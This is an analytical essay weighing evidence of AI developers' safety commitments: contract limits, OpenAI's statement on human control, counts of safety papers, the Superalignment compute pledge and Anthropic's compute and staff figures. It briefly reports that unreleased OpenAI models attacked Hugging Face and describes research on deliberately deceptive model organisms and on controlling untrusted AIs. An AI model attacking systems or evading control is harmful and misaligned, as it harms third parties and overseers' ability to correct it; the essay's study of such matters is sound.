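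The two companies could agree on both limits and still disagree about who sets them. The Pentagon argues that elected governments make the law and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful order. This argument has some force, because Amodei is not an elected official. The argument for a contractual limit is that it still holds when the law changes or doesn't cover the issue. If a contract forbids surveillance only as an example of unlawful use, the government can do whatever the law doesn't count as surveillance, and the legal definition may be much narrower than the ordinary one. So whether OpenAI kept Anthropic's limits depends on the contract's wording. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its board's safety committee reviewed the contract.

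Anthropic's limits pass all three tests. They cover two specific uses, the company lost federal business and was blacklisted for keeping them, and it would have been hard to drop them quietly during a public dispute. OpenAI claimed similar limits while gaining a customer, so outsiders can learn less from its claim about what it would give up. But Anthropic's limits are also much narrower than its mission, because a ban on *domestic* mass surveillance protects Americans and not most of humanity.

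### Altman's statement on control

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant giving up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

Altman and OpenAI have moved towards this position in steps. In November 2025, the company said that nobody should *deploy* superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). By September 2026, Altman was telling the United Nations Security Council that developers shouldn't *train* AI systems without a strong case that they would stay under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).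 Now OpenAI would rather not *build* superintelligence at all than lose control. Moving the limit earlier is a real change, because the models that attacked Hugging Face that summer were unreleased and a rule about deployment would not have covered them.

The essay proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is a limit on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become. This limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want it even for a perfectly aligned AI, since something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The second is a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

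To measure capability they suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

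Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute once everyone has agreed on the text. But the number depends on that text and on how the model divides it into tokens, and a model trained on the text will seem better than it is. A more serious problem is that engineers can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, for example by giving it tools or training it by trial and error on long tasks. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss such gains, which matter a great deal for whether people stay in control, so the "other evaluations" would have to detect many of them.

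As it stands, the statement on control does poorly on the first test. OpenAI gives no threshold, doesn't say what would count as surrendering control, and names nobody outside the company who would decide. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. A developer is unlikely to announce that it has chosen to surrender humanity's control, so almost any project could go ahead under this wording.

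There is a little more evidence about what the companies will give up for safety. Altman and Brockman point out that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't tell how much the pause set OpenAI back, and pausing temporarily after a serious accident is a much smaller step than never building superintelligence. The pause is still better evidence than the essay, because OpenAI did it before asking anyone else to do the same. However, The Tribune cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slower pace.

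OpenAI also decided to publish its perplexity results over time, which would help with the third test. If it keeps publishing, outsiders will see its models improve by that measure, but they won't be able to tell how close the models are to a limit, because nobody has set one.

The Charter and the essay both start from the fear that competition will make companies less cautious. In 2018 OpenAI's answer was to stop competing and help a careful rival. In 2026 Altman and Brockman want "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", with shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The new approach may be more realistic, since no company has to give up its whole business, but it also requires much less of OpenAI on its own.

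### Cheap talk, and who can enforce it

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and doesn't bind them. Careful and careless developers alike gain from saying that they want to benefit humanity, because it pleases customers, officials and job applicants. If both kinds say it, the statement doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The history of OpenAI's tax filings fits this argument rather well, since the statement that survived was the non-binding one about benefiting humanity.

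One reply is that a stated mission can attract researchers who worry about AI, and they are then well placed to notice when managers ignore it. They can object or resign, which makes the mission harder to abandon. This seems plausible, but it works only if the company finds such people hard to replace. Not For Private Gain points to significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, including the head of safety systems, who announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack became public. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and even a resignation over the mission does not show that the mission changed what the company did.

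The legal reply is stronger, at least for OpenAI, because its mission is the purpose of a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* identifies in this case as "all of humanity". Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and worked on health care, education and science. After reviews by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, the company adopted the same mission, and the directors must consider only that mission when they decide on safety and security. Officials could hardly have won these terms without a stated mission to defend. Musk, an early funder, also took OpenAI to trial on the claim that its leaders had betrayed the mission for profit.

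A statement of purpose too vague to forbid anything can still constrain a developer if the law gives someone the job of defending it. This doesn't apply to developers founded as ordinary companies, which have no charitable purpose for an attorney general to protect.

Even for OpenAI, the easiest terms to enforce are procedural. A court in San Francisco can decide whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice or published the Charter, but it would struggle to decide whether a new model benefits all of humanity. In WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, says that people tend to look at whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that whether its product serves humanity is equally important. He doubts that tax forms can show this. OpenAI must now also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year,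 but the law on public benefit corporations largely lets the board decide which benefits and harms to include.

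## Safety research in their publications

A research paper takes far more work than a mission statement, so it should be better evidence that an AGI developer is engaging with safety. But outsiders have to decide which papers are about safety before they can count them.

### Research that serves two purposes

Training on human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and engineers adjust the model to give more answers like those. This makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users or explain how to commit a crime. It also makes the chatbot much more helpful, because a model that has only learned to predict the next word often fails to do what the user asked. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed the technique for safety. The joint project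 with OpenAI for which the 2020 survey coded DeepMind as "active" was early work of this kind.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the numbers inside a neural network into concepts that people can understand. In 2024 one team found where a language model stored concepts such as unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening these. If such methods became reliable, a developer could check whether a model was deceptive before releasing it. But engineers can also use a better understanding of one model to build a more capable one.

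Robustness research aims to keep a system working when its inputs differ from its training data. A driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons, for example, may miss a stop sign of another shape. Fixing this prevents accidents and also lets the company sell its system for riskier uses. Even tests for dangerous abilities can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Testers often give a model tools or extra training to find out how much it can do, and anyone who wants a more capable model can learn from the results.

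Safety research that also improves a product is no less valuable for safety, and companies are more likely to adopt its methods. But a company would do much of this research even if it didn't care about safety, so a paper on human feedback is weaker evidence of concern for safety than a paper on a method with no commercial use.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wanted to use measurements instead of arguments to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. They looked at safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models' safety. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and then advertise this as progress on safety.

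The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most. The capability score of model $i$ is

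$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

which is a weighted sum of its benchmark results. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. This compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

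| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
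| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the answer is unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

By this measure, several popular safety benchmarks were in effect measuring general capability. TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability about as strongly as scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (0.815).

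Ren and colleagues group the negative correlations with the low ones, since a company can't improve these scores by making its model more capable. But −0.67 is a strong correlation. It means the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is a reason for more research on sycophancy.

How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. If one model answering yes-or-no questions is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and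 0.09, however, because the score also improves with accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.95 between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration error.

Companies have presented scores on unsuitable benchmarks as evidence of safety. The BBQ benchmark includes a set of questions with clear answers, which its creators meant as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions correlate with capability at 0.77, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting them as a safety result. A team may do this without intending to mislead, because it picked a benchmark with a reassuring name.

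However, the study measured benchmarks, and a paper can use a capability benchmark for real safety research. For example, researchers who study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do use QuALITY because they need questions that the supervisors can't easily answer. They want to know whether a method helps the supervisors judge better, which the model's raw score doesn't show. Ren and colleagues reply that existing tests don't separate such gains from general accuracy. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show that the methods are useless for safety.

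The correlation also depends on which models were tested. They included a version of Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and models more than a hundred times as large. Across that range, differences in capability will dominate many comparisons, since the weakest models fail at nearly everything. The correlation could be much lower among the leading companies' models, which are closer in capability.

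*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Among the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and misalignment results was −0.44. After the researchers added 19 more, it was −0.16 for all 40. They had predicted a weaker correlation, but the sample is small, and the margin of error still includes −0.44. Models of similar capability from different companies differed in safety, while within a single company the correlation averaged close to zero. What a developer does therefore seems to affect the safety of its models, beyond how capable they are.

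The latest problem is that safety benchmarks disagree with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same capability ranked models consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety concept did not. Safety benchmarks that mostly measured general capability should agree much more than this, so the worry from 2024 can't apply to all of them. The researchers note that low agreement doesn't make a benchmark bad, since a concept such as fairness may have several parts. But low agreement lets a company choose the benchmark on which its model looks safest.

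### Whose paper, and is it about safety?

A count of safety papers also depends on how credit is assigned. Delaney and colleagues gave a company full credit for a paper if it appeared on the company's website or the first author worked there. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) instead divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If a paper had ten authors and only the first worked at Anthropic, Delaney and colleagues would count one Anthropic paper, and Strauss and colleagues would count a tenth of one. If all but the first author worked at Anthropic, Strauss and colleagues would count nine-tenths of a paper, and Delaney and colleagues would count none unless the paper appeared on Anthropic's website.

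Definitions of safety differ even more. Delaney and colleagues counted technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Strauss and colleagues also included research on policy and on the harm done by products already on sale. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition based on the companies' own safety frameworks and put ethics in a separate class. A paper on whether a chatbot discriminates between job applicants would be out of scope in the first study, a safety paper in the second and an ethics paper in the third.

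Silva shows how much the definition of safety matters by comparing the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller. Among the matched papers, Silva's screening put 81% of those they had labelled as ethics in the same class, but only 27% of the 1,882 they had labelled as safety. Most of the other safety-labelled papers went to general machine learning or to a class for reliability and explanation, which Silva kept separate so that ordinary improvements in reliability wouldn't count as safety. Reports that "safety research" has doubled should therefore state whose definition they use.

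Calculating the share of a company's papers that are about safety also requires a total, which could be all its papers, all its AI papers or only those on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Delaney and colleagues counted only safety papers, so their study shows which safety topics the companies chose but not what share of their papers was about safety.

### Eighty papers from three companies

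Delaney and colleagues looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites, used a program to search a public preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in their titles, and checked each result by hand. They initially missed some papers because of an error in their code, and the corrected study includes 80. They sorted these into 11 research areas, choosing the best fit when a paper belonged to several, and used a language model to check their choices.

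They also considered how much incentive companies have to work on each area, whether to protect their reputation, comply with regulation or make their products more useful. The last column of the table summarises their judgements about usefulness.

| Research area | Papers | Does it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Yes, greatly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirectly |
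| Robustness | 10 | Yes, by allowing riskier uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Possibly, through what testers learn |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No, and it could limit them |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes, greatly |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning | 2 | Only by allowing more uses |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Very little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes |
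| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Only by allowing more uses |

Researchers working on safety by design look for alternatives to today's deep learning, such as systems that come with a mathematical proof of their behaviour. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Model organisms are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study the problem, as biologists study mice. Control researchers design safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to get around them, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code.

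The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four have some commercial use. Human feedback accounts for 31, but even in this area Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that bring quick benefits. For instance, they were less hopeful about debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, because it is far from ready for use in products.

Usefulness explains the top of the table well, but not the rest. Customers would pay for an honest AI, yet there were only three papers on honesty. There were none on multi-agent safety, although companies building agents need those agents to deal safely with each other. Delaney and colleagues suggest that some research on honesty was still too theoretical to attract companies. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is unclear whom to blame, so no company has much reputation at stake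 in multi-agent safety.

Companies may even have reasons to avoid some research. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception could attract bad publicity and new regulation. If one of its products later caused harm, a court might be more likely to find it negligent because it had known about the danger. Even so, researchers at Anthropic pioneered this area, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also apparently wrote most of the interpretability papers. (Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 out of 17 in one place, though they count 19 papers in total.)

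Companies want to show that their models have passed tests for dangerous abilities, which gives them a reason to research such tests but also a reason to design ones that are easy to pass. A high number of papers in this area is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They thought this was less likely for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

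A company with a zero in an area may still have worked on it. For example, DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests that measures how well AI systems cooperate, but the search missed the Melting Pot papers for reasons such as a title without the right keywords. Most areas have so few papers that a handful of such omissions could change the order of the lower half of the table.

### One paper in six

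Strauss and colleagues, of the AI Disclosures Project, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They ran a broad keyword search for possible papers on safety and reliability, then used a language model to narrow the results to 1,178 papers and sort them into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security.

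The study's authorship-adjusted table is easy to misread. It lists 255 safety papers and 1,272 papers under "All Generative AI" for the companies, and 438 and 3,140 for the universities. Dividing one number by the other gives 20% for companies and 14% for universities. But the figures labelled "all" evidently leave out the safety papers, because the two numbers for companies add up to 1,527, which the study gives elsewhere as their total. The numbers for universities likewise add up to their total of 3,578. The correct shares are lower:

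| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| Total | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety share | 16.7% | 12.2% |

About one in six of the companies' generative AI papers was about safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight of the universities'.

This does not show that companies put a sixth or a fifth of their effort into safety. Papers are a poor measure of effort because a training run can use tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power without leading to a paper, while a few people might write a safety paper in a couple of months. Staff and computing power would be better measures, where outsiders can get the figures.

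The definition of safety is also broad. The alignment category includes work on making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and the testing category includes performance benchmarks. Much of this could count as capability work by the standard Ren and colleagues proposed.

The 16.7% safety share mostly reflects Google (including DeepMind), which wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 63%. OpenAI wrote 64 and Anthropic 62, so either could have doubled its safety papers with little effect on the overall share. Meta also had 64, but this is probably an undercount because the researchers didn't collect papers from its website.

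Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research had become concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, with little on what happens once people use them. Only 67 of the companies' papers, or 4%, dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and false answers. Six were about behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

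Strauss and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that a company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that its own product does harm, even though it has the best data, its records of how people use its systems. The second is a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger and focuses mainly on unlikely catastrophes.

The paper describes the companies as severely neglecting the risks of deployed AI, but the universities did only slightly better, with 6%. Both figures may be too low because they rely on keywords. The terms listed for medicine include "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. Keywords alone can't easily explain the lack of papers on addiction, though, since "addictive" was one of the search terms. Research before release also has practical relevance,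 since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

### Safety and ethics across the field

Silva's study covers the whole field and extends to 2025. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. A second model's labels matched the first's for 98% of papers on whether they concerned safety or ethics at all, but agreement was weaker on whether safety or ethics was a main aim.

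The number of accepted papers about safety rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences grew about as fast, so ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. The gap was wider at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, which exclude the three devoted to ethics. There, 6.4% of papers were about safety and 4.2% were about ethics.

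Safety research has not replaced ethics research in absolute terms, but it has grown much faster in the same places. The two also differ in focus. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Almost all safety papers (94%) rely on automatic scores, while fewer than 1% use evidence from systems that people are using. This fits what Strauss and colleagues found about companies.

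Silva argues that this narrow view of safety leaves out harm to Black people in particular. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none name Black communities. This is partly because the study normally classes work on social bias as ethics, not safety. Silva therefore also checked how authors described racial harm in all classes of paper. Only 3 of the 254 papers about race used the language of safety, even though some were about the side effects of safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English.

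Catastrophic risks are nearly as rare in the safety papers. Interpretability, attacking models to find weaknesses, and alignment training make up 72% of the total. Research on control, deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk accounts for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The conference proceedings offer little support for the criticism that safety researchers think only about the end of the world.

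Companies seem to publish much of their research on safety evaluations outside conferences. Silva found 11 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities in six years of conferences, while Delaney and colleagues found nine on safety evaluations from just three companies in two and a half years, although the two categories don't match exactly. Silva's study leaves out preprints, workshop papers and industry reports. It also doesn't separate companies from universities, so it can't show how much of the growth in safety papers came from AGI developers.

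### What companies keep to themselves

Companies have good commercial reasons to hide capability work, and hiding it raises the share of their published papers that concern safety. If the five companies in Strauss and colleagues' study had published all of their safety papers but only half of their other work, their true safety share would be 9.1%, not 16.7%. About 560 unpublished papers on other subjects, across five companies and more than five years, would be enough to bring their share down to that of the universities. The higher corporate share might therefore reflect secrecy rather than greater attention to safety.

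There is some evidence of growing secrecy. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research to keep its competitive edge. They also mention DeepMind's move from pure research towards building Google's Gemini models as another likely cause.

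Companies may also keep safety research private. Details of a defence against attacks on a model could help attackers, and publishing a safety method that also makes models more capable helps competitors, and perhaps foreign governments. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness research is especially likely to stay private, while interpretability research can be published with few problems. This makes interpretability look like a larger part of safety research than it is. Secrecy changes safety's share of published research only if companies withhold safety work and other work at different rates.

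These two studies don't count all public safety work. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. Strauss and colleagues also counted web posts but left out system cards, so neither study covers the tests that companies describe when they release a model. OpenAlex, the standard database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect these from the company's website.

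These counts are also getting old. The two that separate companies from the rest of the field end in July 2024 and March 2025, before the newest models and the incidents of 2026.

Finally, a count gives a minor paper the same weight as an important one. Citations are one way to correct for this, and the companies' papers have more of them. OpenAI's generative AI papers averaged 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities. These figures leave out OpenAI's best-known paper on training with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, because the dataset contained only an earlier version with none. Including the full paper would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. Those citations may overstate the paper's influence on safety, since many of the people who cite it presumably only want to build better chatbots.

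## Staff, computing power and money for safety

How a company uses its staff and chips is better evidence of its priorities than its papers are, because staff and chips are scarce. Chips running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time, and a researcher who joins a safety team stops improving the product. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

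The share of a company's resources that goes to safety can vary widely depending on how it is calculated. A hypothetical developer has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 do research, and 100 of those researchers work on safety. It has 40,000 chips and uses 24,000 for customers' requests and 16,000 for research, including 800 for safety experiments. It spends $5 billion a year, including $150 million on safety.

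| Safety share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 of 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Research staff | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| All computing power | 800 of 40,000 | 2% |
| Research computing power | 800 of 16,000 | 5% |
| Spending | $150 million of $5 billion | 3% |

All five figures are true, and the company's press office can choose among them.

Safety's share of a company's total computing power falls whenever its product becomes more popular, because more chips have to serve customers. Measuring safety's share of research computing power avoids this, but leaves out safeguards that run while people use the product, such as filters. Safety's share of staff tends to be higher than its share of computing power because some safety research needs people more than chips. Safety's share of spending would cover both staff and computing power, if companies published it.

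### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". Ilya Sutskever, who later founded Safe Superintelligence, led the team with Jan Leike, head of OpenAI's existing alignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of Leike's old team joined the new one, and quoted him as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

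This was much more specific than anything in OpenAI's mission statements, but less specific than it sounded. The 20% referred to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would have later. The South China Morning Post missed this distinction in its headline, which described the project as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. In the announcement, OpenAI said it would provide the 20% "over the next four years" but gave no schedule. It promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so the new team had no clear claim to all of it.

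Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

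The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence after Altman returned. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Another source said that the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's access to computing power depended heavily on Sutskever's position in the company. The other account is worse for OpenAI, because it implies that the company never seriously tried to keep its promise.

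In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it would reassign them. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". The six sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or shares, but Leike's account under his own name matches theirs. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the team lacked computing power.

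It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could count safety work by other teams. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the rest in the fourth. A company that planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year would still have had little reason to refuse modest requests in the first, let alone to close the team. But the promise was worded so loosely that OpenAI never had to admit to missing a target.

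### A fixed amount and a growing total

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the safety share would have shrunk, because the amount was fixed and the company was growing. If a developer gives safety a fixed amount equal to a share $s$ of its first-year computing power, and its total grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then safety's share of the total in year $t$ is

$$\frac{s}{g^{\,t-1}}$$

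The table shows the three schedules that Kahn's source described, assuming that the total starts at 100 units in the first year and doubles every year ($g = 2$). In the last schedule, safety gets 1 unit a year for three years and then 17.

| Year | Total | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
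| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

On the less generous schedules, OpenAI could have kept its "20%" promise by giving safety 1.3% of its computing power over the four years. If its total computing power tripled each year instead, the share needed over the same period would be 2% on the most generous schedule and 0.5% on the others.

Doubling is only an assumption, but it is probably not too high. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports from the public prospectus that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. That is nearly a fourfold increase, although it is for a different company and measures dollars instead of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic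 have both been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

Even if safety's share of computing power shrinks, a fixed amount may be enough for research on small models, because twenty units support the same number of experiments however many chips the company adds elsewhere. But researchers who want to study the developer's largest models need more computing power as those models grow. To keep safety at 20% of its computing power throughout, OpenAI would have had to give it eight times as much in the fourth year as in the first.

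### Anthropic's sample week

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measurement showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

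These figures have a stated total, which OpenAI's critics could never get from the 2023 pledge. Anthropic counted projects that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and for this reason calls the estimates conservative. Someone still has to judge whether a project on human feedback, for example, serves both purposes equally or mainly safety.

Press coverage soon misstated what the percentages were shares of. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that "between 6 to 12%" of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This turns two shares of different totals into a range and drops the restriction to research. If half of Anthropic's chips were serving customers that week, 6% of research computing power would be 3% of the company's total.

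If research by AI used a fraction $f$ of all research computing power, its safety work alone accounted for $0.12f$ of the total. That can't be more than the overall 0.06, so $f$ was at most one half. If $f$ was a quarter, safety's share of all other research was 4%. Safety therefore made up a larger share of the computing power used by Anthropic's AI agents than of that used by the rest of its research. This may be because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, most of which presumably count as part of the rest. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than such training.

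One week is a small sample, and starting or finishing a big training run could change the share a great deal. There is also no earlier figure to compare it with. Anthropic plans to publish such measurements regularly, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that independent evaluators working inside the company will monitor them. Anthropic would like other laboratories to publish similar figures. They would first need to agree on a method, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard one exists.

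### A hundred people, from what number?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff. Most of those came from the teams that pre-train models, improve them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and run them for users. Reassigning these staff is a more convincing sign of commitment to safety than hiring new people, because it takes staff away from capability work.

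The announcement is hard to interpret without knowing how many safety staff there were to begin with. Adding 100 people would triple a staff of 50 but increase a staff of 500 by only a fifth. Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of its total workforce. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, and total revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The last quarter of 2025 can have added at most about $3.4 billion, so Anthropic had roughly 5,000 to 5,500 employees. A hundred people are about 2% of that, and a larger share of the technical staff.

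How long the reassigned staff stay matters just as much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the moves as part of how Anthropic is using a six-week delay to its next model. If 100 people returned to their old jobs after six weeks, they would have done about as much safety work as 12 people do in a year. A permanent move would be a serious change in what Anthropic does.

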